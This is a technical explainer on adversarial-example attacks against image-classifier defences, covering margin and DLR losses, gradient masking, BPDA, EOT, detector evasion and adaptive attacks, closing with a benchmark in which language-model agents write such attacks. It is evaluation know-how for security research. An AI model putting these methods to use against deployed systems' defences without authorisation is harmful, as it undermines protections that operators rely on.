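Many papers have a results column headed "CW" that does not come from the Carlini-Wagner attack. It comes from PGD with cross-entropy replaced by the margin loss:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x (\max_{i \neq y} Z(x^k)_i - Z(x^k)_y)\big)$$

This attack has no constant $c$, distance term or change of variables, and it doesn't look for the smallest perturbation. *MemLoss* (2025) uses the clearer label "PGD with CW loss" for a run of 40 steps at 8/255. If a paper lists "CW" next to PGD in a table of accuracies at one budget and gives no distances, it probably used the fixed-budget version.

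PGD with cross-entropy and PGD with the margin loss differ only in the loss, so a gap between their results suggests that the loss is responsible. The original Carlini-Wagner attack also uses a different optimiser and starting point, and it can exceed the perturbation budget, so a gap between its results and PGD's could have several causes.

### Small gradients, exact zeros and the sign step

A saturated softmax makes the cross-entropy gradient tiny, but small values alone do not harm $L_\infty$ PGD, because the sign step moves a pixel by the full $\alpha$ whether its gradient is 10 or $10^{-30}$. The step fails only when rounding turns the gradient into an exact zero, as Croce and Hein point out.

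PGD for $L_2$ divides the gradient by its length instead, which also removes the scale. This can fail sooner in 32-bit arithmetic, because computing the length involves squaring each entry, and the square of anything smaller than about $10^{-23}$ rounds to zero. The computed length can then be zero even when the gradient isn't. Dividing the gradient by its largest absolute entry first avoids this.

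Rounding can also distort the gradient before it disappears. In the gradient of cross-entropy, the correct class's logit has the coefficient $F_y - 1$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $F_y$ rounds to exactly 1 when the correct class leads by about 17 logits, so this term vanishes. The terms for the competing classes remain nonzero until the lead reaches about 104. Between those two leads, PGD still takes full-sized steps, but it follows a gradient that contains only the terms for raising the competing logits and not the term for lowering the correct one. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some fast training methods use, the competitors' terms also vanish at a lead of about 17.

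In the rescaling experiment from the previous section, Croce and Hein divided the defence's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. Rescaling didn't change the model's predicted labels, so the large drop in measured accuracy came entirely from PGD becoming more effective.

They also compared losses across 43 models trained for $L_\infty$ robustness. The table shows robust accuracy for six CIFAR-10 models under PGD with momentum, using 100 steps, five starts and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. The last column gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, their sequence of four attacks. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, except for the level-set model, where it is 0.031.

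| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Ratio loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% | 44.04% |
| Replacement training loss, plus adversarial training | 56.01% | 44.36% | 44.87% | 43.48% |
| Replacement training loss alone | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% | 0.00% |
| Level-set training | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% | 40.22% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.48% | 66.67% | 56.61% | 36.45% |
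| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.06% | 65.76% | 48.62% | 26.93% |

On standard adversarial training, the choice of loss changes accuracy by less than two points, and cross-entropy is the most effective. In the third row, the most extreme case, changing the loss cuts accuracy from 86% to under 1%. Varying the PGD settings would not have revealed this. With cross-entropy, accuracy stayed between 85% and 87% across three step sizes, with and without momentum. On the level-set model, all six variants gave exactly 78.94%. Agreement among attacks that share a loss is therefore poor evidence of robustness. In the last two rows, even the margin loss leaves accuracy about 30 to 39 points too high, for a different reason discussed below.

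### Step size, number of steps and number of starts

PGD can also fail when cross-entropy is the right loss, because the search stops too early or starts from a bad point. Logit pairing is the best-documented case. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. They reported that accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9%.

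Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, took the released model and evaluation code and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with up to 1,000 steps at a budget of 16/255 it was 0.6%. The attack reached its chosen target class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The loss surface around the images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, so gradient descent needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The released model is therefore not robust, but the published accuracy of 27.9% remains unverified.

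Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own models and studied two cheaper variants as well. Clean logit pairing compares pairs of unmodified images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. These are their accuracies on 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 0.3:

| Model | Step 0.01, 40 steps, 1 start | Step 0.2, 200 steps, 1 start | Step 0.2, 200 steps, 10,000 starts |
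|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

A larger step size and more steps removed about half of the low-compute methods' apparent robustness, and restarts removed most of the rest. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to an adversarial example. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 100 starts have about a 10% chance of finding an adversarial example, and 10,000 starts almost always find one.

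Adversarial logit pairing kept most of its accuracy on MNIST, but its advantage over adversarial training was small and inconsistent. When Mosbach and colleagues combined it with full adversarial training, it scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% of adversarial training alone. The sound model in the last row, which serves as a control, also lost seven points to the stronger attack, so a new defence and its baseline should be tested with the same attack settings.

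No single step size suits every model. On the bilateral model in the previous table, PGD with the ratio loss and no momentum left accuracy at 54.84% with a step of $\varepsilon/10$ and 35.15% with $2\varepsilon$. On an ensemble defence with a budget of 0.02, the smaller step worked better. PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 5.96% with $\varepsilon/4$ and 17.23% with $2\varepsilon$.

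Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks progress at set points, the first after 22% of the iterations. It halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the iterations since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed between checks. With the margin loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 37 of the 43 models. Most of the exceptions were defences with distorted loss surfaces, where ordinary PGD with the extreme step size of $2\varepsilon$ worked best because it was close to a random search.

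### The ratio loss and AutoAttack

Although the margin loss doesn't saturate, it still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove that dependence:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} Z_i - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

Here $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 6, 2 and 1 with the first class correct, the loss is $-4/5 = -0.8$. Multiplying the logits by 100 or adding 50 to each doesn't change the loss. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and becomes positive when the prediction is wrong.

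The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, with a gradient of zero. The loss therefore requires at least three classes. In the targeted version, the numerator is $Z_t - Z_y$, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest, so that the loss isn't constant when the target class has the third-highest logit.

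The division also changes the direction of the gradient. For a correctly classified image, let $r = -\mathrm{DLR}$, which lies between 0 and 1, and let $Z_{(2)}$ be the second-highest logit. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\nabla Z_{(2)} - (1-r)\,\nabla Z_y - r\,\nabla Z_{(3)}}{Z_y - Z_{(3)}}$$

The margin loss gives the correct class's logit a weight of 1, and the DLR loss gives it $1 - r$, which is 0.2 in the example. If all the competitors have similar logits, $r$ is close to 1 and the correct class's logit has almost no weight in the DLR loss. This low weight helps the attack on some defences and hurts it on others. Across all the PGD variants and models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

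AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps on each of nine target classes
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also with nine targets
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs, with 5,000 queries

An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. FAB's presence means that AutoAttack already turns minimum-norm results into accuracy at a budget.

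Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their ensemble of attacks, on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and the exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

A minimum-norm attack such as FAB is not automatically more reliable than PGD. Either can be the stronger attack, depending on the defence. On the adversarial interpolation model, FAB reduced accuracy to 38.99%, while PGD with the margin loss reduced it only to 66.67% in the earlier table. On a defence that regularises the network's input gradients, FAB reduced accuracy only to 58.13%, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 0.53%.

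AutoAttack, like any other attack, gives an upper bound on robustness. It reduced one discontinuous classifier's accuracy to 18.50%, while Square Attack alone, with twice the queries and ten starts, reduced it to 8.0% on 500 images. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists the best known estimate of each defence's robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

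### When the margin loss itself misleads

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class and one that lowers the logit of the correct class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) showed that one part can overwhelm the other and steer the attack in the wrong direction, even though neither part is zero or random.

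Suppose a classifier has a one-dimensional input and two classes, and moving right lowers the correct class's logit by 3 per unit and the competitor's by 1. The margin loss rises by 2 per unit, so PGD moves right. But the correct class's logit soon levels off, and the label is still correct at the edge of the budget. To the left, both logits rise and the competitor's eventually overtakes the correct class's. PGD could have succeeded by maximising the competitor's logit alone.

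Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance only on pixels where the two parts pull in opposite directions. They sum the absolute gradient over the pixels where the competitor's part is stronger and, separately, over those where the correct class's part is stronger, then divide the larger total by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means balance. Several defences had much higher ratios than standard adversarial training.

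The margin decomposition attack spends its first 20 steps on one of the two parts of the margin loss, switching parts at each restart, and the next 80 steps on the full loss. Both stages start with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and reduce it to zero. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for the four defences with the clearest effect. The "CW" column is for the fixed-budget version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

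| Defence | PGD | "CW" | Auto-PGD with DLR | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 34.19% |

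PGD and "CW" give robust accuracies within 0.3 points of each other on every row, and both are at least 24 points too high. A paper that reports only those two columns appears to confirm its result with a second attack, but it has repeated the same error. The DLR loss does better, probably because it gives less weight to the correct class's logit, which dominated in these models.

More computation barely helped the attack on the interpolation model. On 1,000 images, 100 restarts of 400 steps each lowered the model's accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%. With logit pairing, by contrast, the loss was usable but the attack needed many starts.

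Ma and colleagues traced part of the imbalance to label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class. With ordinary training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under margin decomposition was 0% with or without it. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition stayed at about 44.6%, so the apparent gain was an artefact.

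An ensemble containing margin decomposition came within about 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 17 defences, so it adds little for a tester who already runs AutoAttack. The decomposition is mainly useful for explaining why PGD was wrong.

The original Carlini-Wagner attack uses the same margin loss, so imbalanced gradients may misdirect it too. But it can leave the budget and come back, and Ma and colleagues found that FAB's first steps outside the budget reduced the imbalance. They did not test whether this also happens with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

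### Warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of poor gradients. Each sign comes from comparing an attack with one that should be weaker, or with a result that must hold for any classifier.

| Sign | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss |
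| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Following the gradients is worse than not having them |
| An attack with no limit on size fails on some images | The search is failing, since the attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the attack missed | The examples exist and the gradients do not lead to them |
| A much larger budget does not raise the success rate | The attack is not using the extra room |

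The unlimited attack is the easiest of these tests to run, and it should reduce accuracy to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied it to networks that read marks on ballots. With cross-entropy and a budget of 255/255, which lets every pixel take any value, an iterative attack with momentum still left one network with 16% accuracy. Every iterative attack with cross-entropy had the same problem on that architecture, so running several of them didn't help.

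The effect of adding steps is harder to interpret. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds the criterion that more iterations should raise the success rate. But *MemLoss* treats a flat curve as reassuring, reporting accuracies of 52.23%, 52.13% and 52.10% after 40, 200 and 500 steps. A flat curve can mean that the attack has converged on a good answer or that it can't move. If accuracy falls over the first few steps and then levels off, the attack is less likely to be stuck for lack of a usable gradient, but imbalanced gradients remain possible.

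These signs can reveal a problem, but their absence doesn't rule one out. Ma and colleagues ran all five tests on the four defences in their table, and every model passed. On the interpolation model, PGD succeeded on 27.52% of images, more than a one-step attack (23.06%), a gradient-free attack (24.80%) or examples transferred from another network (10.89%). The unlimited attack reached 100%, and 100,000 random samples per image found nothing that PGD had missed. Yet the model's measured accuracy was still twice its accuracy under AutoAttack.

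*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) makes the same objection for defences that add noise. Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their longer 2019 checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A smooth architecture doesn't rule out masking either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in fully differentiable models with no component designed to break gradients.

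Two checks cover causes the five signs can miss. The first is to count exact zeros in the input gradient, which reveals saturation. The second is to run the attack with cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss from the same starting points, which shows whether the result depends on the loss. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) adds an attack on rescaled logits for the same purpose, and also checks that the loss rises steadily as the perturbation in a one-step attack gets larger.

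### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Gaps between PGD and stronger attacks still appear in new work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a fast form of adversarial training that scores 51.31% under 50-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. This nine-point gap is much larger than the one for standard adversarial training above, which was under one point. Still, 42% is a real improvement over the simplest one-step training, which scored 0% under AutoAttack at that budget.

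*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* reports that its high-temperature models resist untargeted PGD but not targeted attacks. A misleading loss would produce this pattern, because a targeted attack changes the direction of the search but not the model. The paper also combines high temperatures with adversarial training and reports that accuracy under 20-step PGD rises from 42.63% to 49.16%. That gain deserves the same suspicion as the one from label smoothing until a targeted attack or AutoAttack confirms it.

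Some attacks also modify cross-entropy instead of replacing it. Yu's MIFPE loss divides the logits by the gap between the two highest before applying the softmax, and treats that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. Logits of 600, 200 and 100 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which give probabilities of about 0.60, 0.22 and 0.17, so none of them rounds to zero. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), 100 iterations with this approach gave results comparable to AutoAttack's 4,900 for untargeted attacks.

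*DAWA* deals with defences that add dummy classes to the network's output. AutoAttack perturbs the input to raise some other logit above that of the true class, but against these defences that logit can belong to a dummy class, which does not count as a wrong label. The attack can therefore fail even when its gradients are accurate and its loss is well scaled.

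## Defences with non-differentiable, random or detecting parts

An attacker computes the gradient with the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of every step between the pixels and the loss. Suppose a defence puts the image through a step $g$, such as JPEG compression, before the network computes its logits $Z$. At a changed image $x'$, the gradient of the loss $f$ is

$$\nabla_{x'} f = J_g(x')^\top \, J_Z(g(x'))^\top \, \nabla_Z f$$

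where $J_g$ and $J_Z$ are the matrices of derivatives of $g$ and $Z$. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss changes only the last factor. That is enough when the softmax is saturated, but if $J_g$ is zero or random, the product is useless with any loss.

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows directly from a defence's design, and they distinguish three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence is randomized. Exploding or vanishing gradients arise in very deep computations, where the product of many derivatives becomes huge or tiny. Each form requires a different change to the attack, and an attack redesigned for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

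### Non-differentiable steps

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) computes the loss with the real defence and computes the gradient with a differentiable stand-in for the faulty step. Many defences try to clean the image, so $g(x)$ is close to $x$ and the stand-in can be the identity function. The matrix $J_g$ then drops out. If $f(u)$ is the margin loss of the bare network at an image $u$, the Carlini-Wagner objective becomes

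$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(g(x'))$$

and the attack follows the approximate gradient

$$2(x' - x) + c\, \nabla f(u)\big|_{u = g(x')}$$

The distance term needs no approximation and measures the change to the image the attacker submits, before any cleaning. The change of variables multiplies this gradient by $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$ as usual. The test for success must run the real $g$, because the search for $c$ depends on the result.

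A defence might round each pixel to the nearest tenth and have a margin of $10(0.53 - u)$, where $u$ is the rounded value. A pixel at 0.42 rounds to $u = 0.4$, which gives a margin of 1.3. The derivative of rounding is zero, so an attack with exact gradients never moves the pixel. BPDA treats that derivative as 1, so the slope of the margin becomes −10 and the attack raises the pixel until it passes 0.55. Then $u$ jumps to 0.6, the margin falls to −0.7 and the label changes, after the pixel has moved about 0.13. An attacker who also removed the rounding from the forward pass would stop just above 0.53, which the real defence rounds to 0.5, leaving the label unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the non-differentiable part on both passes either failed completely or was many times less effective. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are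 inexact.

BPDA also works for a non-differentiable layer inside the network, and the stand-in need not be the identity. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of bits, one for each level that the pixel exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers attacked it with their own method for discrete inputs, which left an accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the $k$-th of $l$ bits with

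$$\min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

which rises steadily once the pixel exceeds that level. They write that rounding this function down gives the original bits, but in fact only rounding it up does. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and to 1% at about half the budget.

The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% achieved with ordinary adversarial training at the same perturbation budget. The original evaluation had shown a warning sign: examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack did.

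### Random steps

A randomised defence makes a new random choice each time it classifies an image, for instance about which pixels to drop. The attacker knows how the defence makes these choices but cannot predict the next one. A gradient from one draw may help only against that draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the loss over $n$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ at every step:

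$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{r_j}(x')$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each step costs $n$ backward passes.

Applying the margin loss's floor before or after averaging over random draws can change the gradient. Suppose $\kappa = 0$ and two draws give margins of −6 and 2, so the attack succeeds on the first and fails on the second. Averaging the margins first gives −2, which the floor raises to zero, so the loss provides no gradient. Applying the floor to each draw first gives $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$, and the gradient comes from the draw on which the attack still fails.

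The test for success also has to cover several draws. In a strict version of their test, Athalye and colleagues counted an example only if it fooled the defence ten times out of ten. Even this test can produce false successes in a minimum-norm attack, which keeps the closest success from any step. An image that fools the defence half the time passes a ten-draw test once in 1,024 attempts, so a run of 10,000 steps may well keep an image that passed by chance. A tester should check the final image again with fresh draws.

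One of the defences they broke resizes an ImageNet picture from 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then pads it with zeros at random to 331 × 331, giving 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack left an accuracy of 32.8% because it used a small, fixed set of these combinations and overfitted to it. The designers thought an attack over more combinations was computationally impossible, but EOT only needs to sample from them. An attack using EOT reached its target class on every image at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

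Breaking some defences takes both BPDA and EOT. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image with a non-differentiable procedure. BPDA alone left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 50% for a version with adversarial training. Adding EOT, with 40 random draws averaged per step, lowered these to 15% and 32%. The same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%, so ME-Net, like thermometer encoding, made adversarial training less effective, probably because its designers trained the network on examples from an attack too weak for their own defence.

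Averaging can also help against a defence with no randomness. Tramèr and colleagues studied one that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It has gradients, but a tiny change to the image activates different units and makes the loss jump, so each gradient is valid only in a very small region. To attack it, they added random noise to the image and averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps. Accuracy at 8/255 fell from the reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version.

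### Very deep or repeated computations

Some defences clean the image by running an optimisation of their own. The derivative of such a loop exists in principle, but it passes through so many stages that it vanishes or explodes. Reparameterisation avoids the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker needs a differentiable function $h$ with $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, and minimises

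$$\|h(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(h(z))$$

over $z$. Here $h$ takes the place of the tanh formula in the Carlini-Wagner attack's change of variables. The search can find only images that $h$ can produce, so it may miss closer adversarial examples.

Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST image with the nearest image that a generative network can produce, then classifies the replacement. Athalye and colleagues used the generator as $h$ and found adversarial examples among its outputs. A perfect search for the nearest image would return these examples unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is approximate and changed them enough to make the attack fail. The researchers then switched to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore depends on errors in the defence's search, and a better attack might lower it.

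### The nine defences of 2018

These cases come from a study by Athalye and colleagues, who examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They used PGD for $L_\infty$ budgets and the Carlini-Wagner objective for $L_2$, with 100 to 10,000 steps.

| Defence | Obstacle | What overcame it | Test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Pixels become bits | BPDA | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 0% |
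| Input transformations | Non-differentiable, partly random | BPDA and EOT | ImageNet, $L_2$ | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detector | High-confidence examples | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly dropped units | EOT | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | EOT | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long cleaning procedure | BPDA | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 9% |
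| Defense-GAN | Long cleaning procedure | BPDA, in part | MNIST, $L_2$ | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | – | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | – | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.015 | 15% |

The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and Defense-GAN partially. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts all seven as circumvented, which overstates the result for Defense-GAN. The last two are forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claims.

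BPDA was also more useful against defences with long computations. PixelDefend's designers thought vanishing gradients made an end-to-end attack impractical, and reported 46% accuracy under attack. BPDA skipped the cleaning procedure on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

### Attacking a classifier and its detector together

A detector rejects inputs that look adversarial, so the attacker needs an image that gets the wrong label and passes the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers with their $L_2$ attack. They changed only the loss, in two main ways.

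The first treats "detected" as an extra class. Let the classifier have $N$ classes with logits $Z_i$, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's score, positive when it rejects the image. The combined classifier has the outputs

$$G(x)_i = Z(x)_i \ \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z(x)_j$$

The attack then runs on $G$ as if it were an ordinary network. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the target is the second class and the detector's score is 0.4. The extra class's logit is 1.4 × 5 = 7, so the margin loss is 7 − 3 = 4. Later in the attack, the logits are 3, 6 and 1 and the score is 0.1. The classifier now outputs the target label, but the extra class's logit is 6.6, so the loss is still 0.6. If the score then falls to −0.1 with the same logits, the extra class's logit drops to 5.4, below the target's 6, and the image evades both the classifier and the detector.

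This construction requires the largest logit to be positive. If the largest logit were −2, a detector score of 0.5 would give the extra class a logit of −3, so that class would not be chosen even though the detector rejects the image. Adding the same constant to every logit fixes this without changing any label.

The second way adds the detector's score to the objective as a separate term. Carlini and Wagner used it against kernel density estimation, which compares the network's last hidden layer with its values on training images of the same class and rejects unusual inputs. Their objective was

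$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \big(f(x') + \max(-\log K(x') - \varepsilon,\ 0)\big)$$

where $K$ is the estimated density. They set the threshold $\varepsilon$, which is not a perturbation budget here, so that the new term reaches zero once the image looks more typical than half of the training images. They first ran the ordinary attack and then started this one from its result, which allowed a different $c$ for each stage.

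A straightforward loss that combines the classifier and the detector can still fail. Another detector runs the network 30 times with dropout, which switches off random units, and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner treated "detected" as an extra class, the detector still caught 60% of their examples. The detector computes its score from probabilities, so no single value of $c$ worked for the whole descent.

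They then left the detector out of the objective and summed the margin loss over several dropout draws, which stayed fixed throughout the attack. This is EOT with fixed draws. If every draw gives the target class, the outputs hardly vary and the detector does not flag the input. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10 give different answers

Carlini and Wagner measured how much farther from the original image an adversarial example had to be to evade each detector. Without a detector, the mean $L_2$ distance on MNIST was 2.05.

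| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class added in training | 2.26 | Less than 5% farther |
| Separate detection network | 2.31 | Less than 5% farther |
| Detection network on inner layers | – | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Kernel density estimation | 3.81 | Ineffective even against the ordinary attack |
| Variation under dropout | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times farther |

Kernel density estimation nearly doubled the distance between original and adversarial images on MNIST, making the changes large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it gave the adversarial image a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so it could not reliably detect attacks.

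Testing a detector only on MNIST can be misleading. One detector used principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a weighted sum of patterns. It identified adversarial digits by their unusual weights on the last patterns. Those patterns cover mainly the border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST but slightly brighter in adversarial examples. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

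Dropout is an exception to the general trend because it increased the distance proportionally more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten defences not completely broken, although a change of 1.1 was still invisible on CIFAR-10.

Weak attacks had also inflated the original results. The inner-layer detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack that was not adapted to the detector, the best version caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of natural images.

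### Why no fixed attack is enough

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, but it was often copied from an attack on an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and showed that every one was less robust than its designers had claimed. All the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one team that did not reply. The attacks required no new techniques, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

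One of the thirteen defences, a detector, shows why the Carlini-Wagner attack is not enough on its own. The detector adds random noise to an image and checks how far the logits shift in favour of other classes. A minimum-norm example lies at the decision boundary, so noise easily changes its label and the detector flags it. PGD has the opposite problem: it keeps increasing the loss, which produces examples with suspiciously high confidence.

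Tramèr and colleagues took a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The resulting adversarial example has logits like those of an ordinary image, with neither unusually low nor high confidence. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 10% to 17% of the examples, depending on its settings. Applying EOT to the same loss reduced detection to 0%. The designers had also tried EOT, but with PGD's usual loss, which produced examples with unusually high confidence.

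A similar loss defeated a far more complicated defence, which used three networks to calculate four terms for each class, combined the terms into a logit, and rejected images with unusual class probabilities. The designers' own attacks were clearly not working, because they failed even at a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one differed much between classes. PGD on that term alone cut accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the detector still caught 10% to 20% of the examples. Trying to minimise the detector's own statistic was slow and unsuccessful.

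On CIFAR-10, the defence calculated everything from the features of a standard image network. Tramèr and colleagues therefore minimised the squared distance between the features of $x'$ and those of a natural image from another class. Minimising this one term made every later quantity look normal, and the attack succeeded on every image. A loss with many terms is harder to minimise because the terms can conflict and each needs a suitable weight.

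Some of the thirteen defences required little change to the attack. One defence compressed each MNIST image before classifying it and was reported to have over 75% accuracy against changes to 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the model and ran the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack otherwise unchanged. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network. It can therefore be a good starting point if it is run on the whole defence.

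The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that most evaluations of defences for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) still use fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones. For image classifiers, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a continuing cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new defence. Adversarial training has held up better, but it reduces accuracy on clean images and does not protect against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

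### Agents that write their own attacks

A language model could in principle adapt an attack to a defence by reading the defence's code and writing the attack itself. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal value with perturbations of at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, or 0.3 on MNIST.

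Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 published implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but only 6 or 9 published implementations (the paper gives both figures). These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Breaking all 51 implementations is probably impossible, because they include adversarially trained models that may keep more than half their accuracy under any known attack.

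Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps to see where the agents failed. Of the 51 implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run correctly on an image and made 22 of those differentiable. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and an iterative attack on 11. Many failures were therefore ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated version of a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version.

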